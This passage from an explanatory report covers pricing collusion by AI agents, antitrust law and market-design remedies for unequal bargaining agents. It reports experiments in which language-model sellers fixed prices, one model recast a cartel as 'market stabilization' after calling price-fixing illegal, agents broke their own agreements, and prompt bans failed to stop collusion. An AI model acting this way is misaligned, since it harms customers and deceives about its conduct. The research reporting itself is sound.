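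An agent therefore doesn't need to be more capable than its rival to take the larger share of a collusive profit. It only needs to charge slightly less than a rival that won't respond. The same tactic would lose money against a rival that punishes price cuts, as the Q-learning programs did. A firm whose agent faces an unfamiliar model would have to find out which kind of rival it is. A more capable agent might be better at this, but none of these experiments tested that.

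Calvano and colleagues also found that when two Q-learning sellers had different costs, collusion raised the higher-cost seller's profit proportionally more. At the widest cost difference they tried, the ratio of a seller's profit to what it would have earned in competition was 44% higher for the higher-cost seller than for the other.

### Do more capable models collude more?

In experiments by Keppo and colleagues, models of different sizes still colluded. When a 32-billion-parameter model competed with a 14-billion-parameter one, prices ended 21% above the competitive level, almost the same as with two large models, but took 458 rounds to get there instead of 195. In the run that the researchers describe in detail, the larger model held a fairly steady price early on while the smaller one experimented and then learned to follow. The larger model later settled at $1.75 and the smaller at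 $1.80, so the larger model probably earned more. That is only one run, and the two models came from the same family.

Comparisons between models give mixed evidence on whether more capable models collude more. Two patient agents running on GPT-5-mini raised prices 57% above the competitive level, compared with 22% for the smaller DeepSeek model. But when Fish and colleagues repeated their experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort, the agents earned only about half of the possible extra profit, while GPT-4 had earned close to all of it with the same opening instructions. The four models in Lee's study were each their maker's cheapest, yet they ranged from strongly collusive to unable to settle on a price.

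Skilled people seem more likely to keep prices high. Fish and colleagues describe a study by Han, Huffman and Liu in which managers with strong cognitive skills preferred to keep prices up, while less skilled managers undercut more, started more price wars and made less profit. A language model may not need great skill to conclude that it should keep prices up, since its training text contains plenty of warnings about price wars.

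These comparisons don't show the effect of test-time compute. GPT-5.2 reasons longer than GPT-4 but is also a different model, and Lee turned reasoning down for every seller. To measure this effect, an experiment would have to run one model at several levels of reasoning effort in the same market, first on both sides and then on only one.

All the pricing experiments also use a formula to represent customers. In a real market, some customers might send agents to look for a better price, but if every shop charges $50, forty agents will find the same price as one. Collusion removes the better offers elsewhere that make running more agents useful. It is an open question whether a strong buyer's agent could break the collusion, for example by promising a large order to the first shop that cuts its price.

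### When rivals buy from the same supplier

Two rival firms that use the same model may start at the same price. Before they had seen any prices, all 220 of Lee's Gemini sellers opened at exactly 3.00 and all 220 Claude sellers at exactly 2.50. Sellers who want to coordinate without talking normally have to find a price that both regard as obvious, and copies of one model can do this in the first period.

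Whether firms that share a supplier collude depends on the model. Four copies of DeepSeek's model ended much closer to competition than four copies of Claude. A supplier could still affect a whole market at once, since updating its model might change the pricing of every firm that uses it. Lee could not rule out that a supplier had changed a model between the two days of the experiment.

A supplier that passed information between its customers would be a more serious problem. The companies in these experiments supplied the same model to every seller but did not pool the sellers' private data. Fish and colleagues made sure that their agents' messages would not be used to train later models. They note that such training could in theory pass information indirectly between competitors, but they did not study this.

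The evidence from real markets is about older pricing software. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues (2024), which found that in places with two stations, margins rose after both adopted pricing software but not when only one did. The finding fits the idea that collusion needs compatible programs, though it does not show that the two stations used the same supplier. Keppo and colleagues say that firms started using language models for pricing too recently for large-scale public data to exist.

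### Agents that can email each other

When agents can send messages, some of them openly propose price-fixing. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in simulated businesses, has several models run competing vending machines at the same location and lets them email one another. Futurism reported that in a test from early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 coordinated prices with its competitors and the price of bottled water rose to $3.

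The later results differ from model to model. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (June 2026), Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three models to propose fixing prices. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, and GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 wrote that price-fixing was "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered presenting a price agreement as "market stabilization". Even so, it finished behind both other models. Because there were only five of these runs, Andon Labs also looked for cartels in other business simulations, and found them in 9 of 12 runs with Fable 5 and 4 of 12 with Opus 4.8. The difference may be partly because Fable 5 wrote about six times as many emails to other agents.

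Agreements made this way do not hold well, because nothing binds the agents to them. In a July 2026 test, three agents were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch report that Reece (2026) quotes. If 300 customers a day all chose the cheapest machine, Sol would make a daily profit of $192 at $2.14, compared with $65 if all three machines charged $2.15 and split the customers evenly. Over the whole test, Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol two and the Chinese model Kimi K3 one, according to Vending Times.

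The agents in these tests knew or suspected that no real customer would suffer, and Fable 5 used this to justify some of its behaviour. The tests are better evidence of what models can propose than of how often they would propose it for a real shop.

Telling agents not to collude has had mixed results. When Keppo and colleagues told two patient GPT-5-mini agents not to collude, the agents' prices fell from 57% above the competitive level to 29% below it, barely above cost. In the market-division game of *Institutional AI*, prohibiting collusion in the prompt did not reduce it. A seller gains nothing from an instruction that pushes its price down to cost, and an outsider could not easily check whether the seller had included it.

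### What competition law covers

American antitrust law generally requires an agreement between competitors, so it is probably legal for two agents to settle on a high price just by watching each other. An exchange of emails about a minimum price is much closer to ordinary price-fixing, even if software wrote the emails. Fish and colleagues quote a May 2026 speech in which Daniel Glad, a Justice Department official responsible for criminal enforcement, said, "'The model did it' is not compliance."

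In the leading American case, the Justice Department sued RealPage, which sells software that recommends rents, in August 2024. It alleged that competing landlords had given RealPage private data about their leases and received recommendations based on everyone's data. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage would stop using rivals' current private data to recommend rents and train its models on private data only if it was at least a year old. Keppo and colleagues see their results as support for this approach, because prices fell when one agent could not see its rival's past prices.

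California changed its antitrust law from January 2026 to cover pricing methods that two or more firms use and that draw on competitors' data. Firms may not use such a method as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or pressure others into adopting the prices it recommends. Plaintiffs can also now bring a case without first ruling out that the firms acted independently. New York's law, passed in October 2025, applies only to home rentals but is stricter, barring landlords from setting rents with software that combines data from several owners. RealPage challenged that law in court.

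The European Union relies on its general ban on agreements and "concerted practices" between competitors, which still allows each firm to adapt independently to its rivals' prices. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, a firm is responsible for its pricing algorithm much as it is for an employee.

Two shops that each buy the same language model and let it read public prices would probably fall outside all of these rules unless their agents also made an agreement. In California the model might count as a shared pricing method, but a plaintiff would still have to show a conspiracy or coercion. The owners might not know anything was wrong. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, its answer was no.

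Even with a broader law, regulators would find it difficult to decide whom to hold responsible. Lee points out that the firm that raised the price gained least from the increase, and the firm that gained most had only followed.

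## Can market rules reduce the advantage of the stronger agent?

Some market rules can help a buyer whose weak agent faces one strong seller. They change how the two sides trade, so that a more capable model, longer reasoning or a faster reply gives the seller less of an advantage. Each rule reduces some forms of compute advantage but not others. Antitrust law protects customers from sellers that act together, so it does not help this buyer.

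### A second seller

If the laptop's seller takes 88% of the surplus, as o3 did from Gemini 2.5 Flash in the Yale tournament, the price is $477 and the buyer gains $23. Now suppose a second seller has the same laptop and won't sell for less than $340. The buyer's agent tells each seller the other's latest offer and buys from the other when one stops cutting its price. The second seller stops at $340, so the first sells for just under that. The buyer gains about $160, and the strong seller's gain falls from $177 to about $40.

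The second seller's minimum limits the price, even though the buyer's agent is no better at bargaining. If the strong seller holds out for $477, the buyer goes to its rival. Clever arguments therefore help only if they convince the buyer's agent that the strong seller's laptop is better or that it should stop asking around.

The ceiling is the second-lowest of the sellers' minimum prices, and each additional seller lowers it by less than the one before. The table assumes that each seller's minimum is equally likely to be anything from $300 to $500.

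| Sellers the buyer can reach | Average ceiling on the price |
|---|---|
| 2 | $433 |
| 3 | $400 |
| 5 | $367 |
| 10 | $336 |
| 40 | $310 |

A buyer with forty agents has an advantage of up to $57 a laptop over one who can reach only five sellers. A marketplace could remove this advantage by forwarding every request to every seller. If it also passed on binding offers, sellers would know that a rival offer was real, which a buyer's agent cannot prove on its own.

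This protection fails if the buyer's agent accepts the first proposal it receives, as most did in Microsoft's simulated market, or if the sellers keep prices high together. It also doesn't help a firm that needs a part only one company makes.

### One price for everyone

A shop that charges everyone the same posted price leaves agents nothing to haggle over. A buyer's agent only has to compare the price with the most the buyer will pay, which a very simple program can do.

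Suppose the laptop seller's minimum is $300 and buyers' maximums are spread evenly between $300 and $500. The table compares a shop that posts its most profitable single price, $400, with a strong agent that haggles with each buyer and takes 88% of the surplus.

| Average per buyer | Haggling | Posted price of $400 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a sale | 100% | 50% |
| Seller's gain | $88 | $50 |
| Buyer's gain | $12 | $25 |
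| Total | $100 | $75 |

Buyers as a group gain twice as much, but some lose. A buyer willing to pay $500 gains $100 instead of $24. A buyer willing to pay only $350 used to gain $6 and now goes without a laptop.

Under posted prices, the seller still chooses the price and can use a lot of computing power to choose it well. A seller that shows each buyer a different price, based on what it has inferred about that buyer, restores the stronger agent's advantage. Posted prices also remove a strong buyer's advantage, so a retailer of Walmart's size has little reason to accept them from a small supplier.

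### Sealed bids

When several buyers want the same laptop, the seller can ask each for one secret bid. This removes the conversation in which agents could use anchoring, flattery or fake system messages. Buyers may still gain from bidding strategically, depending on what the winner pays.

In a Vickrey auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose a buyer values a laptop at $500 and the best rival bid is $420. If he bids $500, he wins and pays $420. If he bids $450, he pays the same price, and if he bids $410, he loses the laptop and the $80 gain. Bidding $600 changes the result only if a rival bids between $500 and $600, in which case he overpays. His best bid is his true value whatever the others do, so a one-line program that bids this value does as well as the most capable model.

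If the winner pays his own bid instead, he should bid less than $500. How much less depends on what he expects his rivals to bid, and a better model may guess that more accurately.

Tomašev and colleagues consider auctions as a way to allocate resources fairly among agents and settle conflicts between their users' preferences. An auction gives everyone the same rules but still favours whoever has the most money. In a Vickrey auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. This requires an honest auctioneer, since a seller who could see a top bid of $500 might invent a rival bid of $499. With only one buyer and one seller, there is no second bid to set the price.

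### Batches instead of races

Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed that stock exchanges use frequent batch auctions instead of processing orders one at a time. The exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then match them all at a single price.

In the earlier example, a firm was offering 1,000 shares at $100.01 each when news raised their value to $100.05, and five rivals raced to buy before it could cancel. With batches, the firm has until the end of the interval to cancel. A rival that is ten millionths of a second faster benefits from its speed only if the news arrives in the last ten millionths of a second, about one time in 10,000. If the firm fails to cancel, the five rivals' orders land in the same batch and they bid the price up to about $100.05, so the firm loses almost nothing.

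A marketplace for AI agents could hold sellers' proposals for, say, a minute and then show them to the buyer's agent together, in random order. Some models favour options near the top of a list. Random ordering would not correct that bias, but it would stop sellers from exploiting it by answering first.

Batching proposals would increase the value of compute used for better reasoning. With a one-minute interval, a slow but capable model has time to reason and submit its proposal. Batching therefore helps sellers with capable models and long reasoning budgets. Buyers may benefit if the proposals improve, but the sellers do not become more equal.

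Requiring rival shops to change prices at the same hour would remove the higher prices that result when one shop can reprice faster than the other, but it would not stop the shops from learning to keep prices high together.

### A program that blocks losing deals

A simpler protection is a program that compares every deal with the principal's limit before the agent can accept it, the kind of check Liang and Xu recommend for weak models. Ordinary code is better for this than a language model because an opponent's messages can't change how it compares two numbers. The program can also store the true limit of $500 while the agent is given only a target of $420, so an opponent that tricks the agent learns only the target.

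The check would allow a price of $499. It prevents the costly mistakes that weak agents made in simulations, but the agents still bargain over the rest of the division.

A neutral intermediary that knew both limits could do more. If it set the laptop's price halfway between $300 and $500, the agents would have nothing to bargain over. But each principal could gain by misreporting its limit. If the buyer claimed a maximum of $440 and the seller was honest, the price would fall to $370. If the seller also misreported its limit, claiming a minimum of $450, the intermediary would find no possible deal and both would lose the sale. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem applies to intermediaries too, so no formula can remove this problem entirely without a subsidy. The principals would also have to trust the intermediary, and a platform that earns a percentage of each sale would benefit from high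 prices.

### When bidders must compute what they are bidding for

The Vickrey auction makes bidding simple for a bidder who knows what the item is worth. A haulage firm bidding for a new delivery route may have to work that out by planning its whole schedule with and without the route. Larson and Sandholm showed in *Strategic Deliberation and Truthful Revelation* that the firm's best use of its computing power can then depend on what its rivals do, even though honest bidding is still best once it knows the route's value.

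Suppose two firms bid for the route in a Vickrey auction. Firm A can compute a schedule at almost no cost, and that schedule will make the route worth either $1,000 or $200 to A, with equal odds. Computing a schedule costs Firm B $80, and B's schedule will make the route worth either $600 or $100 to B, also with equal odds. Without a schedule, the route is worth nothing to either firm.

If B computes its own schedule immediately, it wins only when its value is $600 and A's is $200. That happens a quarter of the time and earns B $400, so its expected profit is $100 minus the $80 cost of computing the schedule, or $20. If B first pays $10 to estimate A's value, half the time it finds that A's value is $1,000, gives up and saves the $80. Its expected profit rises to $50. B does better by using computing power on its rival's problem, which Larson and Sandholm call strategic deliberation.

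They then asked whether better rules could make this pointless. They proved that no market of the kind they studied can always meet four requirements at once:

- The market does not do the agents' computing for them.
- No agent gains by computing what the deal is worth to another agent.
- No agent gains by sending signals that would convince the others that its true value is impossible, such as bidding as if the route were worth more than it is.
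- What the agents do affects the outcome.

The result covers markets in which agents report only what they have worked out about their values, such as sealed-bid auctions, auctions with rising prices, and posted prices that an agent accepts or rejects. It assumes that computing is costly, that each agent's value depends only on its own information, and that its gain is that value minus the price and the cost of computing. Any set of rules for such a market fails for some agents and computing costs, but not necessarily for all. Picking the winner at random meets the first three requirements, but only by ignoring the bids.

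The proof depends on what B learns about A during the auction. If B learns nothing, it has a reason to compute A's value. Suppose instead that A must announce whether its value is high before B starts computing. If B believes the answer, A should always say yes. When A's value is low, at $200, lying keeps B away and A gets the route for nothing, a gain of $200. If A tells the truth, B computes its schedule and outbids A half the time. The other half of the time, A wins and pays B's bid of $100, so its average gain is $50.

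Larson and Sandholm's 2005 restatement, *Mechanism Design and Deliberative Agents*, notes that strategic deliberation seems most likely when agents differ in their ability to compute. These rules are therefore most likely to fail when one agent has a compute advantage. In the example, though, the firm with expensive computing is the one that looks at its rival's problem, and this protects it from wasting $80. A's advantage comes from finding a valuable schedule cheaply. If A wins because it can serve the route more efficiently, the auction has put the route to good use, and a rule that cancelled A's advantage would reduce total surplus.

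Larson and Sandholm suggest relaxing one of the requirements. A market could guarantee that agents gain nothing from strategic deliberation, provided their abilities differ only a little. It could learn something about the agents' computing costs and tell them when to start or stop computing. Or it could pay agents with low computing costs to work out values for everyone. An online marketplace that gave both sides a free estimate of a used laptop's value would be a simple version of this last option. The weaker side would save the most, but both would depend on the marketplace's estimate.

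### Who has a good agent

Trading rules cannot do much for someone who has a weak agent or none. Sharp and colleagues divide this problem into availability, quality and quantity. Availability is whether a person has a working agent. Access to a good model is not enough, because an agent also needs software that connects it to shops and payment systems. Quality covers reasoning, speed, reliability, access to tools and disposition. Quantity is the number of agents a person can run.

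Advantages in the number and quality of agents compound, so a firm with many excellent agents gains more than one with many poor ones. Some people get better results than others from the same agent. Posted prices help even people without agents. Sharp and colleagues also treat control over access to websites and databases as a source of power, and suggest open technical standards to stop whoever controls access from shutting agents out.

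One remedy is to tell people which model is bargaining for them, since participants in Anthropic's trial did not notice when they had the weaker one. Most people would learn little from the model's name alone, so a useful label would show how well the model buys and how well it sells, because some models are much better at buying. Shahidi and colleagues expect users to accept worse decisions in return for less effort, so some people would still choose the weaker agent. Telling the other side which model it faces could backfire, because an opponent that knows the model can practise against it.

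Market rules could also set minimum standards for agents. According to Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön*, Anthropic's researchers point out that American stockbrokers must seek the best available price and that brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. The researchers think agents may need a similar certificate and a test of whether they have understood their clients. A test of understanding could work like Project Swap, which compared each agent's ranking of ten books with its owner's. Bargaining skill is harder to certify, because an exam with easy opponents would miss the mistakes that agents make only against a hard bargainer such as o3.

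Governments could also provide agents. Sharp and colleagues discuss "universal basic agency", a baseline level of AI assistance for every citizen, and ask whether a public agent or subsidies for private ones would work better. A public agent might not need an expensive model, given how much training on negotiations improved the small Qwen3-8B as a buyer. But backing a single provider may lock people in and reduce competition. Equal agents also wouldn't guarantee equal splits, because one role can be easier than the other.

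### Loyalty to one side, fairness to the other

An agent can bargain badly for its user because someone else controls it. Sharp and colleagues raise the idea of a legally enforceable fiduciary duty, which would require an agent to act only in its user's best interest. This matters most when one company's agents serve both sides, as Alibaba's do on 1688. The duty would forbid such a company from steering a buyer's agent towards a higher price, but it would not make a weak agent better at bargaining.

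Loyalty to a user also doesn't determine how hard an agent should push. In October 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was asking law firms how lawyers represent a client while respecting a fair outcome. Two people familiar with the company's thinking described the talks, and Anthropic declined to comment, according to NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?*. The company is looking for "negotiating norms" for when its users' interests conflict, including in haggling, customer-service disputes and salary negotiations. The Insider reports that Anthropic is also studying how insistent its agents should be.

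Restraint led to very little loss in Project Swap, but in a sale every dollar an agent concedes comes from its own user. The supply-contract study gives a rough idea of how much users might lose. GPT-5.2, which reasoned about fair splits, took 66% of the surplus when it bought from Qwen3-Max, while Gemini 3 Pro took 79% from the same seller. On the laptop, that difference would be $26. Fair-mindedness may not explain all of it, since the two models differ in many other ways. A company that trained its agents to hold back would also be asking its users to accept worse prices when bargaining with rivals' agents that did not hold back.

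Anthropic is also considering how agents can judge whether other AI systems are reliable without growing ever more suspicious. Signed instructions, which Realtid compares to a power of attorney, might help. A document that proves an agent's authority assures the other side that the deal will be binding. If it also showed that the buyer would pay up to $500, the seller would ask for $500. But a signed limit of $420 that the buyer could not quickly change would work like Schelling's commitments, and would be as useful to a weak agent as to a strong one.

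### Unequal advisers before AI

Sharp and colleagues note that societies already tolerate large differences in access to legal and financial advice, and ask whether differences between AI agents deserve a stricter standard. According to NDTV Profit, Michelle Vaccaro, who led the MIT competition, says AI agents could give people who cannot afford a professional negotiator similar expertise, but warns that they could widen the gap if the best systems remain available mainly to the wealthy.

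Suppose that, before AI, one buyer haggled for himself and paid $470 for the laptop, while a richer buyer hired a skilled negotiator who got it for $410. With AI, the first buyer's cheap agent gets it for $425 and the second buyer's top model gets it for $405. The better model still gets the lower price, but both buyers pay less than before, and the gap between them shrinks from $60 to $20. You would miss this improvement if you compared only the two agents.

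Strong models are also cheap to use for a single negotiation, with o3 estimated to cost less than a dollar. The gap between rich and poor buyers could therefore be small for ordinary purchases if both can get the same agents.

The gap between a buyer and a large firm is harder to close. A firm can train a model on thousands of its own negotiations and use it with every customer at once, while a skilled human negotiator can handle only a few deals at a time. This difference in scale is the best reason to treat agents differently from human advisers. But Sharp and colleagues also suggest that widely available consumer agents could limit the power of large firms by comparing prices, negotiating and spotting deceptive practices.

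Intervention has its own risks. Capping the power of agents could hold back innovation. Heavy requirements could lead developers to withdraw from smaller countries, leaving people there with no agent. Governments that act early do so before they know the technology's effects, but if they wait, it may be too entrenched to change.

Trading rules such as batching and automatic limit checks avoid some of these risks because they do not restrict which models people can build or use. But marketplaces have to adopt them, and one that charges a commission on the sale price may not want a rule that makes its sellers compete harder.
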